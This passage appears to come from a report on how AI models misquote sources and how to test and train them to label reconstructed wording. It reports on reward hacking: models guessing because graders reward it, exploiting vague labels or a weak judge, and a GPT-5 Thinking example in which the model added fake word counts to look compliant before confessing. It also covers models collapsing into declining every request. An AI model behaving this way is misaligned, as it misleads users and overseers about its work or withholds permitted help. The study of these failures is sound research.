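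The test can't show whether a tool would have reproduced an excerpt correctly, because the researchers supplied the wording. They also ran each query only once, on products from early 2025. Even so, their count of ChatGPT's hedged answers is about the closest any of these studies comes to scoring disclosure.

### Quotations in answers about the news

In December 2024, BBC researchers put 100 news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, asking them to use BBC News sources where possible. The BBC normally blocks these assistants from its website but lifted the blocks for the test. Forty-five journalists then reviewed 362 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. The BBC published the results in February 2025 as *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants*.

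The BBC reported that 13 per cent of the quotations from its articles either differed from the original or didn't appear in the article cited. It got this figure by dividing eight faulty quotations by the 62 answers that contained BBC quotations. Since one answer can contain several quotations, the share of faulty quotations was at most 13 per cent and may have been well below it.

After the singer Liam Payne died, his family remembered his "kind, funny and brave soul" in a statement. Perplexity changed "funny" to "loving" when quoting it, and a reader would have no reason to suspect the change. A quotation missing from the cited article may still be real. Perplexity's quotation from a police source on the death of the broadcaster Michael Mosley appeared in a different BBC article from the one it cited.

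The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, then joined the BBC in a larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of the same four assistants 30 shared questions in May and June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers, of which 1,053 contained direct quotations. The table shows how they rated the quotations, as a percentage of those 1,053 answers, and omits "don't know" ratings.

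| Assistant | Answers with quotations | Significant issues | Some issues | No issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 190 | 4 | 23 | 71 |
| Perplexity | 311 | 11 | 26 | 62 |
| ChatGPT | 262 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Gemini | 290 | 20 | 36 | 34 |
| All four | 1,053 | 12 | 28 | 55 |

The report's headline figure for quotations is that 12 per cent had significant issues, meaning problems that materially affected the quotation's accuracy. The share rises to 40 per cent with smaller faults included, which also matter to someone who needs exact words. Both figures cover attribution as well as wording, because the journalists also checked who had said the words. ChatGPT, for example, attributed a remark by Ukraine's economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, to Volodymyr Zelensky.

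In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity put a fair paraphrase in quotation marks. The leader of the Unite union had said that its members couldn't afford "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation", but Perplexity quoted her as objecting to "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". It also seems to have invented two other quotations in the same answer, which it attributed to the union and the city council. In another answer, Perplexity used a speaker's exact words without quotation marks, so the reader couldn't tell them from a paraphrase.

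The broadcasters have an interest in the result because they are asking regulators to hold AI companies to account. However, they hid the assistants' names from the raters and checked every significant issue, and readers can easily compare the published examples with the originals.

The 13 per cent and the 12 per cent don't show a trend, because the BBC counted individual quotations, the EBU counted answers, and the two rounds used different versions of the assistants. The EBU (2025) said its members wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no 2026 round seems to have followed. In July 2026 the EBU was still citing the October 2025 results, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The figures therefore describe products that are well over a year old.

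The questions are a bigger limitation than the age of the products, because nobody asked the assistants for exact words. A question like "Why does Zelensky not wear suits?" can be answered without quoting anyone. Copilot included quotations in 28 per cent of its answers and Perplexity in 46 per cent. The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, but this isn't evidence of how often they would decline to quote, since they could answer without quoting.

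The ratings also don't separate answers written with the article open from those written from a search snippet or from memory. An altered quotation could be a copying error or a reconstruction, which a developer would fix in different ways.

### Verses and Hadiths

*IslamicEval 2025* (Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on quotations from the Qur'an and from Hadiths, which are reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said, did or approved. The organisers gave six models 251 questions and asked for evidence from both sources. Experts in Islamic studies marked every passage that a model presented as a verse or a Hadith and judged whether it was correct.

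| Model | Verses quoted | Correct | Hadiths quoted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 1,104 | 84% | 654 | 59% |
| Fine-tuned Gemma-2-9b with retrieval | 1,634 | 82% | 467 | 63% |
| Fine-tuned Gemma-2-9b | 548 | 65% | 372 | 38% |
| Jais-13B | 151 | 42% | 83 | 27% |
| Qwen3-8B | 379 | 7% | 55 | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 797 | 5% | 564 | 0.5% |

These are small models, so the table isn't a guide to what a leading model would do. It does show that the number of quotations is a poor measure of their quality. Llama quoted 564 Hadiths and got about three right. Retrieval made Gemma considerably more accurate, but 18 per cent of the verses it quoted were still wrong.

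The teams in the competition wrote programs to check these answers. The best program for finding the quoted passages scored 90 out of 100, and the best program for judging whether a quotation was correct was right 89.8 per cent of the time. A program that assumed every quotation was correct would have been right 70 per cent of the time.

Correcting the errors was far harder. The best program scored 68.2 per cent and the second-best 66.6 per cent. A program that labelled every error impossible to correct would have scored 67.5 per cent, because most of the wrong passages did not correspond to any real verse or Hadith. Mubarak and colleagues concluded that it is better to prevent misquotations while the model is writing, for example with retrieval.

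In *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, Rushdi, Khan and Akengin point out that every program had to give a verdict on every passage. They added a step that compares seven sets of model outputs and abstains when disagreement is high. Abstaining would let a checking program send doubtful passages to a human expert. But the checker abstains after the first model has already presented its quotation to the user.

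Teams in the 2026 competition had to make finer distinctions, labeling the claimed source and a Hadith's chain of narrators separately from its text and deciding whether each citation was relevant to the question (Magdy, 2026, *Call for Participation*). None of the four tasks tested whether the model had disclosed that it was quoting from memory.

### The same words with and without a label

Much larger studies do not measure disclosure either. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined 761,495 citations by ten models with web search and found that 30.6 per cent distorted their sources. They compared each sentence's claim with the content of the cited page, so a faithful paraphrase inside quotation marks would presumably have passed.

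Raters need to judge the wording of each answer separately from how the model presented it. Suppose a user asks two models for a sentence from a speech that neither can open, and both write the same plausible sentence. One presents it as the speaker's words, and the other says it is a reconstruction. A rater who checks only the wording will give both the same mark, although only the first model misled the user.

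### A fuller test

A fuller test would ask explicitly for exact words and vary whether the model can get them. Three of the five conditions in the table use the warning about citations from *Noland v. Land of the Free*, so that only the availability of the text changes among them.

| Source | Request | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| In the context | The warning in *Noland*, with the opinion attached | The court's sentence, with no caveat |
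| Retrievable | The same warning, with a search tool and no attachment | The court's sentence, after opening the opinion |
| Famous but unavailable | The opening of the Gettysburg Address, with no tools | The sentence, marked as from memory |
| Obscure and unavailable | The warning in *Noland*, with no tools or attachment | A paraphrase, and where to find the opinion |
| Nonexistent | A sentence from page 41 of *The Enemies of Voltaire* | That the model knows of no such book |

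Testers should use the tool log to decide which condition a request belongs to. If the search tool returned a login page instead of the opinion, the request was for an unavailable source, even if the test's designer meant the source to be available. Testers can also use the log to catch a model that recites a sentence correctly from memory and then claims to have copied it from the page. They should run each request several times, because the same model may copy a sentence in one run and paraphrase it in the next.

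Software can score exactness with a string match against a stored copy of the source. For presentation, each answer goes into one of three groups. The model offered the words as exact, labelled them as a reconstruction, or declined to give any wording. A paraphrase without quotation marks belongs in the last group. Three measures follow:

false-verbatim rate = inexact answers offered as exact ÷ all answers offered as exact

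over-labelling rate = exact answers labelled as reconstructions ÷ all exact answers

share declined = requests declined ÷ all requests

Users can treat the false-verbatim rate as the chance that an unlabelled quotation is wrong. Over-labelling does less harm, but it makes users check or discard correct quotations.

A real test needs a fourth group for answers marked "from memory". That label is true whether or not the words are exact, so a correct line marked "from memory" isn't over-labelled. The example below leaves this group out to keep the arithmetic simple.

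### Two hundred requests

Suppose a model receives 200 requests, 40 in each condition. All the counts are invented.

| Source | Offered as exact, and exact | Offered as exact, but wrong | Labelled, but exact | Labelled, and inexact | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the context | 38 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrievable | 34 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Famous but unavailable | 18 | 4 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Obscure and unavailable | 0 | 12 | 1 | 20 | 7 |
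| Nonexistent | 0 | 8 | 0 | 14 | 18 |
| All | 90 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 30 |

The model offered 120 answers as exact, and 30 of them were wrong, a false-verbatim rate of 25 per cent. It labelled 10 of the 100 answers that were actually exact as reconstructions, an over-labelling rate of 10 per cent. It declined 30 of the 200 requests, or 15 per cent.

The 25 per cent depends heavily on the mix of requests, so the results for each row are more useful than the total. A developer who tested only the requests in the first two rows would find 6 wrong answers among 78, or about 8 per cent, and might release the model for uses in which the source is often missing.

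In the last two rows, every quotation the model offered as exact was false. The false-verbatim rate would be 100 per cent however many it offered, so it can't show whether a new version has improved. A better measure for these rows is the share of requests that produced a false quotation, which is 30 per cent for the obscure source and 20 per cent for the nonexistent one.

The labels on the 14 answers about the nonexistent book don't make those answers acceptable. A user who reads that a passage is "reconstructed from page 41" will still believe there is a page 41. The test should record separately whether the model treated the book as real.

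With 120 quotations offered, chance could also change the result considerably. If the requests are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the 25 per cent runs from about 18 to 33 per cent. Two models that score 25 and 20 per cent on a test of this size may be equally reliable. To show that a five-point difference is real, a test would need roughly 1,100 offered quotations from each model.

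### Declining or labelling everything

A model that declines every request never gives a false quotation, but it is useless. Copilot came closest to declining every request in the Tow Center test. The three measures expose this and the other simple ways to look good, as the table shows for the same 200 requests.

| What the model does | False-verbatim rate | Over-labelling rate | Share declined |
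|---|---|---|---|
| Labels some answers, as above | 25% | 10% | 15% |
| Gives the same words with no labels | 41% | 0% | 15% |
| Gives the same words and labels them all | None offered | 100% | 15% |
| Declines everything | None offered | No exact answers | 100% |

The second row shows that without the 40 correct labels, 70 of the 170 quotations reach the user as false verbatims instead of 30.

The share of requests declined also needs to be broken down by source, because declining is right when the book doesn't exist but a failure when the text is attached. In the example, the model needlessly declined only 2 of the 80 requests where the source was available to it. That is a fairer measure of excessive caution than the overall share declined, which was 15 per cent.

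### Several authentic editions

A test that stores only one version of a text will mark an exact quotation of another version as wrong. For example, the five surviving copies of the Gettysburg Address in Abraham Lincoln's handwriting differ. The most widely reprinted version has "on this continent", but the two earliest copies have "upon this continent".

If the user names an edition, only that edition should count. Otherwise, the software can accept any edition on a fixed list:

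exact if N(q) occurs in N(E₁), or in N(E₂), … or in N(Eₘ)

Here q is the quotation, each E is a complete edition and N is the normalization described in "Checking a quotation against its source". The whole quotation must match a single edition. Otherwise a blend of two Bible translations could pass because each half is authentic.

IslamicEval settled these questions in advance. The organisers put Qur'anic quotations into one standard script, checked Hadiths against six authoritative collections, and counted wrong diacritics (the small marks that show vowels) as mistakes. Before scoring corrections, they removed marks that only reflect a writing convention.

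Translated quotations are harder to test. Most of the broadcasters in the EBU study worked in languages other than English, and an answer that quotes Donald Trump in Finnish can't contain his exact words. A test should ask for the words in their original language or name a published translation.

### Test texts that enter the training data

Once a test is public, later models may train on it. They can then memorize its obscure passages and score higher without getting any better at recognizing when they can't quote a source accurately. Publishing a list of the test's invented books can also make them less useful as test items, because a search for *The Enemies of Voltaire* will start to return a real page that mentions it.

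*Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard from a competition on detecting false statements in Arabic. The organisers never released the test sets. Teams submitted their programs as notebooks, which the organisers ran on the hidden questions.

This works for open models that the organisers can run themselves, but a commercial developer receives every request sent through its API, so it is safer to test commercial models on new documents each round and retire them afterwards. The designers should also save a copy of every web page on the day of the test. Seo and colleagues could retrieve only 58 per cent of the addresses their ten models had cited, and the failures were concentrated on forums and question-and-answer sites. If a test drops every quotation whose page has gone, the remaining sample will over-represent sites that are easy to check.

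### Judges that accept plausible wording

A language model is a poor choice for judging exactness, because it may accept a quotation with the right meaning but the wrong words. Suppose a judge accepts one in five of the 30 wrong quotations in the example and makes no other mistakes. It will count only 24 as wrong, and the measured false-verbatim rate will be 20 per cent instead of 25. A string match avoids this error and costs less.

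Presentation does require some interpretation, since models can label a passage in countless ways. A language model can sort the answers if people have checked a sample of its decisions. Seo and colleagues had three people label 200 examples for each of their measures and compared the majority view with the judge's, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

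Their judge's kappa was between 0.79 and 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa is more informative than percentage agreement when one group is much larger than the others. If a model offers 90 of 100 answers as exact, a judge that puts every answer in that group will agree with the human raters 90 per cent of the time, but its kappa will be 0. The sample should therefore include plenty of labelled and declined answers, even if they are rare in the test.

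The raters also need a rule, such as MCAIR's disclosure standard, for vague wording. If "Lincoln said something like" counts as a label, a model can put it before every quotation and never be marked wrong.

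## Training a model to label reconstructed text

A model that presents invented wording as exact may have learned to do so from the way people grade it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If p is the probability that the model's best guess is right, then

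expected score for guessing = p

expected score for abstaining = 0

so guessing is the better bet whenever p is above zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. On such tests, a model that admits its uncertainty will rank below an otherwise identical model that always guesses.

Suppose somebody asks for the warning in *Noland v. Land of the Free* and the model can't open the opinion. The chance that its sentence matches the court's is perhaps one in a thousand. But if the grader is a lenient language model that accepts one in five inexact quotations, an invented sentence scores about 0.2 points on average, while the truthful answer, "I don't have the text", scores zero. A search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores higher whenever the search fails.

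Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for mistakes and telling the model about the deduction. Each question would include a threshold t, and a wrong answer would lose t ÷ (1 − t) points. At t = 0.9 a mistake loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only if the answer is more than 90 per cent likely to be right. They proposed this for tests, but a developer can use the same scoring in training.

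### Training models to quote more

In 2023 and 2024, researchers at Johns Hopkins University tried something different. They wanted models to reuse more wording from trusted sources, so that readers would have less to check. Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, measured this reuse with a score called QUIP, short for Quoted Information Precision:

QUIP(Y; C) = 25-character sequences in Y that occur in C ÷ all 25-character sequences in Y

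The score compares the model's answer with a collection of texts, usually Wikipedia, using overlapping sequences of 25 characters (about five words), each starting one character after the last. Genuine Wikipedia pages averaged 99.9 per cent, while documents from a general collection averaged 17.0 per cent. A reading of 50 answers from each of four ranges of the score found false statements in 20 per cent of the answers in the lowest range and 6 per cent in the highest.

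They then added instructions to their questions, such as "Answer according to Wikipedia." The best instruction raised QUIP by 5 to 105 per cent, depending on the model and the dataset. The gains were small for the version of ChatGPT they tested. On questions people had typed into Google, "Answer according to Wikipedia" raised its QUIP score from 32.8 to 34.3. A prompt that introduced the answer as "a direct quote" from Wikipedia raised the score only to 33.8 and lowered the share of correct answers from 32.9 to 27.6 per cent.

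Training had a larger effect. *Verifiable by Design* (Zhang, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced Quote-Tuning, which needs no human labels. For each question, the model writes several answers and software ranks them by QUIP. The software then looks for pairs of answers that are similar in length but whose scores differ by more than a set amount. If several pairs qualify, it keeps the one with the highest average score. If none do, it discards the question.

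The researchers trained the model on these pairs with *direct preference optimization*, which makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. The quantity to minimize is

loss = −log σ(β log[π(y₊) ÷ π₀(y₊)] − β log[π(y₋) ÷ π₀(y₋)])

Here y₊ is the answer with the higher QUIP and y₋ is the other one. π is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gives it. σ is the function MCAIR used to turn a number into a risk, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts.

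With 20,000 training questions available, Quote-Tuning raised the QUIP of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 34.9 to 54.5. Sampling 32 answers from the original model and keeping the one with the highest QUIP reached 50.4. The training also generalized to questions from a Reddit forum, where the score rose from 26.8 to 41.4. Similarity to reference answers stayed about the same.

A high QUIP doesn't make an answer a reliable quotation. In one example, the tuned model wrote that the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar had won an award "a record six times", and the whole answer scored 60.6. The answer had no quotation marks, so a reader couldn't tell which words came from Wikipedia without the researchers' software. The score can also stay high when a small change reverses a quotation's meaning. If a model drops "not" from the thirteen-word clause in *Noland* about lawyers who haven't read what they cite,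 38 of the 61 sequences still match the opinion, which gives a QUIP of 62, higher than the tuned model's average.

### Training models to quote less

Developers may also want a model to quote its training data less, because reciting it can infringe copyright or reveal private information. In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) trained models to prefer a paraphrase to the memorized original. They gave a model the first 64 tokens of passages from a million web documents and compared its next 32 tokens with the real text. They kept the 16,000 passages it reproduced most closely and had a larger model paraphrase each one. They then used the same kind of preference training as Quote-Tuning, with the paraphrase as the preferred text.

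The training also reduced recall of passages that users might want quoted. The researchers asked for the openings of out-of-copyright books and poems. They counted an opening as recalled if more than half of its first 50 words appeared in the answer in the right order, so even a "recalled" passage could contain many errors. For Tulu3-8B, a small chat model, the share of openings recalled fell from 28.0 to 5.5 per cent.

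To avoid this, the researchers trained another version with a copying setting in the system prompt. The model learned to prefer the paraphrase when the prompt included "Copying: No" and the original when it included "Copying: Yes". They mixed these pairs with ordinary preference data to preserve the model's other abilities. The table shows the percentage of passages reproduced under each of the study's rules.

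| Version of Tulu3-8B | Web passages | Requested quotations |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.9 | 28.0 |
| Original, with an instruction not to copy | 16.0 | 17.3 |
| ParaPO without the switch | 15.7 | 5.5 |
| ParaPO with "Copying: Yes" | 16.1 | 27.5 |
| ParaPO with "Copying: No" | 7.6 | 10.5 |

The switch therefore preserved nearly all of the model's recall of quotations. The design makes sense for a chatbot because requests for a famous poem and for a new one need different behavior. But Chen and colleagues didn't score whether the model's answers indicated which kind of text they contained. A model trained to paraphrase memorized text could still put the paraphrase in quotation marks.

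None of these methods teaches a model to label its quotations, because their scores depend only on the wording. Adding a label can lower a QUIP score. If a model quotes 125 characters of Wikipedia perfectly, all 101 of the 25-character sequences match and the score is 100. If it adds "[from memory, not checked]", the extra sequences don't occur in Wikipedia and the score falls to 79. Quote-Tuning could then choose the unlabelled answer over the labelled one.

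### String match as a reward

In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes answers, a program gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A string match is an attractive reward for quotations because it takes little compute and a plausible paraphrase fails it.

Adjali, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *EAGER*, used one to train a model that lists the events in a text. For an attack, the model might have to give the word that denotes the event, along with the attacker, the target and the place, all copied from the source. Their *groundedness* reward is

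R = ½ × (share of event words found verbatim in the source + share of details found verbatim)

Adding this reward to basic ones for accuracy and format raised the average accuracy score from 27.36 to 28.73 out of 100. The model invented less, but it also left out 2,422 more details, the largest increase for any reward the researchers tested. They attribute this to excessive caution. The formula rewards the share of the model's spans that match, so leaving out a doubtful span can only help, provided at least one remains.

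The same formula would have a worse weakness if applied to quotations, because a two-word quotation would get as much credit as a full sentence. This follows from the arithmetic and isn't one of the EAGER findings. A model could get the maximum score by quoting "the pleading" from *Noland*, which is verbatim but useless. A minimum length would block that fragment, but the model could then quote an irrelevant sentence or the entire opinion.

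A better reward would also compare the quotation with the passage the user asked for. In the table, this reward is J, the word overlap from the repair method in FullCite, if the quotation occurs in the opinion, and 0 if it doesn't.

| What the model quotes | In the opinion? | Overlap with the requested clause | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full clause | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "the pleading" | 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
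| The clause without "not" | 0 | 0.92 | 0 |
| The entire opinion | 1 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

EAGER contains similar counterweights. One reward depends on how many of the expected events and details the model lists, and another penalizes spans that are too long. With all six rewards, accuracy rose to 30.79 and the increase in missing details shrank to 956. Using such counterweights for quotations requires training requests for which the developer already knows the correct passage.

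The improved reward still has the problem described at the start of this section. If the model can't open the opinion, it gets zero reward whether it says "I don't have the text" or invents a sentence, so training doesn't favor the honest answer.

### Rewarding abstention

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a model 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, and compared this with a reward of −1 for both abstaining and being wrong. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If one answer abstains and another is wrong, the second scheme scores them equally, so GRPO favors neither, whereas the first scores the abstention higher, so GRPO reinforces it.

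The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, when given retrieved documents. The figures are percentages of questions.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| Two-level reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| Three-level reward | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |

The two-level reward produced the highest share of correct answers and almost eliminated abstention. Compared with it, the three-level reward lowered the share of correct answers by 3.7 percentage points and halved the wrong answers. A developer who looked only at accuracy would choose the two-level model, which is the worse choice for a quotation tool.

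Rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer make answering worthwhile whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong, which is a low standard for a quotation. Adding 1 to each reward and dividing by 2 gives 1, 0.5 and 0, and the middle number is the probability of being correct that an answer has to exceed. With the deduction from Kalai and colleagues, the rewards become 1, t and 0 after a similar change, so the two schemes differ only in the reward for abstaining.

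Both require somebody to know the right answers. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, used the model's own token probabilities instead. They had each model answer the training questions and calculated the average log-probability of the tokens in each answer. They then trained the model to reply "I'm not sure" to the questions with the lowest averages and to repeat its original answers to the rest.

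On new questions, the original Llama-3.1-8B got 44.5 per cent of its answers wrong. After training, it answered only 38 per cent of the questions and got 16.4 per cent of those answers wrong. A version trained with correctness labels got 14.9 per cent of its answers wrong, and the researchers found no statistically detectable difference between the two methods on any of their six models.

The method's weakness is confident errors, which accounted for 36 per cent of all items. In these cases the training target is the model's own wrong answer, so a model that confidently writes "Luke, I am your father" would be trained further to write it. The method is attractive because it saves effort, but it saves less with quotations, because a developer who has the source text can get correctness labels from a string match with little effort. Token probabilities also may not track exact wording at all,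 a separate doubt covered in "Whether a model can tell that it is reciting".

### When a model learns to abstain every time

If the reward for abstaining is too high, a model can learn to abstain every time. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 for success, c for a safe fallback and 0 for an error, with c between 0 and 1. They tested this in a maze where a small network could either reach the goal or walk to a safe square that was easy to reach. With standard training methods and c at 0.3 or above, the network learned to go to the safe square every time. With c at 0.1, it stopped using the safe square.

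The standard methods, called policy gradients, maximize the average reward:

J = p_S + c × p_F

where p_S is the probability of success and p_F the probability of falling back. At each step, the algorithm adjusts the network in proportion to how much a small change would improve J. In a simple model with one adjustable score per outcome, the push towards success is p_S × (1 − J). Suppose that c is 0.4 and the model falls back 99.8 per cent of the time, with success and error at 0.1 per cent each. The push is then only 0.0006. Success would pay more than twice as much as the fallback, but it has become so rare that training hardly moves towards it.

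The researchers' method, GracefulRL, maximizes a different quantity:

J′ = (1 − c) × log p_S + c × log(1 − p_E)

where p_E is the probability of an error. The logarithm of a tiny probability changes very quickly, so in the same example the push towards success is about 0.6, a thousand times stronger. In practice the algorithm gives more weight to whichever good outcomes are rare. If one of 16 sampled answers succeeds and the other 15 fall back, the success gets 25 times the weight of each fallback. The researchers add a small constant to keep such weights from growing too large.

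Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, was trained on mathematics problems at five values of c. Each value came with an instruction, from "Be very optimistic" at c = 0 to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing" at c = 0.8. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, the most careful instruction cut errors from 79.1 to 8.9 per cent, while correct answers fell by 3.1 percentage points. The model must have abstained on at least 73 per cent of the problems, which is reasonable, since it had been getting most of them wrong.

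The same model also abstained more appropriately on unanswerable questions about subjects such as history and medicine, though it had been trained only on mathematics. In a version of Minesweeper, rewarding caution even increased the success rate, from 67.4 to 77.4 per cent, while the error rate fell from 17.0 to 6.0 per cent. Standard training with the same reward collapsed there too, and that model never won a game.

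TruthRL used a standard method with a reward equivalent to c = 0.5, and its models kept answering, which is evidence that collapse isn't inevitable. Llama's starting success rate may be part of the reason. In the maze, standard training worked when c was below the network's current success rate, and Llama started at 48.8 per cent on CRAG, close to 0.5. But a Qwen model that started at 30.6 per cent, without retrieved documents, didn't collapse either. Arora and colleagues describe the problem as depending on the model and the task, so a developer should watch the abstention rate during training whichever method they use.

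### A three-level reward for quotations

For quotations, the fallback can be a label instead of silence:

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Exact text offered as exact | 1 |
| A reconstruction labelled as one | c |
| A false verbatim | 0 |

If p is the probability that the text is exact, the model's average reward is p for offering it as exact and c for labelling it as reconstructed, so offering it as exact gives a higher reward only when p is greater than c. This is an inference from experiments on factual questions, mathematics and games, which didn't measure how well a model learns to label quotations.

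The rule sets a limit on how much a model should quote from memory. If each token is correct with probability q, a quotation of n tokens is worth offering as exact only if

n < log c ÷ log q

With q = 0.99, the limit is 22 tokens, or about one sentence, when c = 0.8, and five tokens when c = 0.95. If the model recalls each token with probability 0.999 instead, the limits rise to 223 and 51 tokens. Training with this reward would therefore teach a well-calibrated model to keep remembered quotations short, in line with the earlier advice on fragments.

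The invented results in "Testing how a model handles requests for exact words" show what different values of c would encourage. In that example, the model supplied wording for 170 requests and got it exactly right for 100 of them. The table gives the total reward when the words stay the same and only the labels change. For simplicity, every labelled passage earns c.

| What the model does | c = 0.5 | c = 0.7 | c = 0.9 |
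|---|---|---|---|
| Labels 50 passages, as in the example | 115 | 125 | 135 |
| Labels nothing | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Labels everything | 85 | 119 | 153 |
| Labels only obscure and nonexistent sources | 126.5 | 137.5 | 148.5 |

At c = 0.9, labelling every quotation scores highest, because the quotations the model would otherwise leave unlabelled aren't reliable enough. That policy might suit a lawyer, but users would have to check passages the model had copied correctly from an attachment. At 0.5 and 0.7, the best of these policies is to label according to whether the source is available. A model can learn that policy without any insight into its own memory, because the tool log and the kind of text provide most of the information.

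A high value of c can also discourage searching. Suppose a model that searches produces an exact quotation 85 per cent of the time. If a labelled reconstruction earns 0.9, the model gets a higher average reward by reconstructing the text than by searching for it. The reward program should therefore check the tool log and give nothing for a labelled reconstruction when the model could have opened the source.

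The label itself creates other loopholes. A model could write nonsense, call it a reconstruction and receive c. It could also receive c with a vague label or an invented source, either of which can distort a test. An answer should receive c only if it has a specific label beside the passage, a real source and roughly the right content. Software can check the first two fairly well, but a human or a language model has to judge the content, which brings back some of the leniency towards plausible text. Giving the same c to an honest paraphrase with directions to the source would reduce the incentive to write long reconstructions.

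GracefulRL would also change the rule for doubtful quotations. Suppose training can change only how often a model labels a passage, and the passage is exact with probability p. If p is below c, maximizing the average reward means always labelling the passage, while maximizing J′ means presenting it as exact, without the label, in a fraction (1 − c) ÷ (1 − p) of answers. With c = 0.8 and p = 0.1, the model would omit the label 22 per cent of the time, and 20 per cent of its answers would be false verbatims. Real training may do better, because a batch of samples with no exact quotation doesn't train the model to offer one. But a developer who needs very few false verbatims should probably set c higher with GracefulRL than the simple rule suggests, and measure the resulting rate directly.

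Reinforcement learning can reward a label only if the model sometimes writes one. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) explain that if every sampled response is an answer rather than an abstention, a higher penalty for mistakes has no direct effect, because the algorithm compares the responses only with each other. A developer could first fine-tune the model on examples of good labels, much as the parent-interview model learned to copy exactly from examples.

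Developers could make those examples by adapting a method that Wei and colleagues used as a baseline. They sampled 256 answers to each question and, if none was right, changed the training target to "I don't know". For quotations, a program could sample many attempts at a passage and check each against the original with a string match. If none matches exactly, the target becomes a paraphrase or an answer labelled as reconstructed. The test passages must come from sources not used in training, because a model can also raise its reward by memorizing the training passages.

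The best value of c depends on the use. Arora and colleagues trained one model to respond to five levels of caution, and a quotation tool could do the same with instructions such as "for a court filing". Numbers in the prompt may work less well. When Terven and colleagues raised the stated confidence threshold from 0.65 to 0.85, the share of questions answered by one of their trained models fell by only about two percentage points.

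### Leaving the label to a second step

A model might also write its answer as usual and report on it afterwards. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to do this. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a *confession*, a report on whether the answer met each of its instructions and where the model was uncertain. A separate reward model scores only the confession's honesty. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so the model doesn't lose reward by admitting a fault.

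In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a word count after each sentence to make the letter look correct, then acknowledged in its confession that it had not met the requirement. Across tests meant to provoke bad behavior, the model broke an instruction and didn't confess in 4.4 per cent of all answers. The share of violations that went unreported must have been higher, unless every answer contained one.

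OpenAI also trained a model with a weak judge. The model learned to exploit the judge in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate. This is encouraging for quotations, because a model might admit in a confession that it had quoted *Noland* without opening it, and software could check that admission against the tool log. But OpenAI reports that most of the violations missed by confessions occurred when the model was confused. A confession is therefore unlikely to catch a popular misquotation that the model has memorized as correct. The confession also comes after the answer, so an application would have to read it and add a label before showing the quotation to the user.

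The other option is to leave the model unchanged and train a separate component to decide which answers to show. Terven and colleagues compared this with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B. They trained a *selector*, a small addition to the same model, on 8,000 question-answer pairs to estimate how likely an answer was to be right. The system showed an answer only if the estimate exceeded a threshold.

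On trivia questions, the system answered 30.9 per cent of the time with the selector, compared with 20.2 per cent with a simpler filter based on the original model's confidence. The share of shown answers that were wrong fell from 23.0 to 14.5 per cent. The changes to reinforcement learning gave inconsistent results across repeated runs, although those runs took about 24 hours, compared with 2 for the selector. The experiment was small, so it isn't strong evidence against reinforcement learning.

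For quotations, software could run a string match when the source is in the context and use the selector otherwise. If the estimated chance of exact wording was below c, the software would add "[from memory, not checked]", so the model could not omit the label. The selector would need training on the kinds of source that users ask about. Terven and colleagues trained a selector on trivia, and it scored worse than a system that never answered when tested on questions people had typed into Google.
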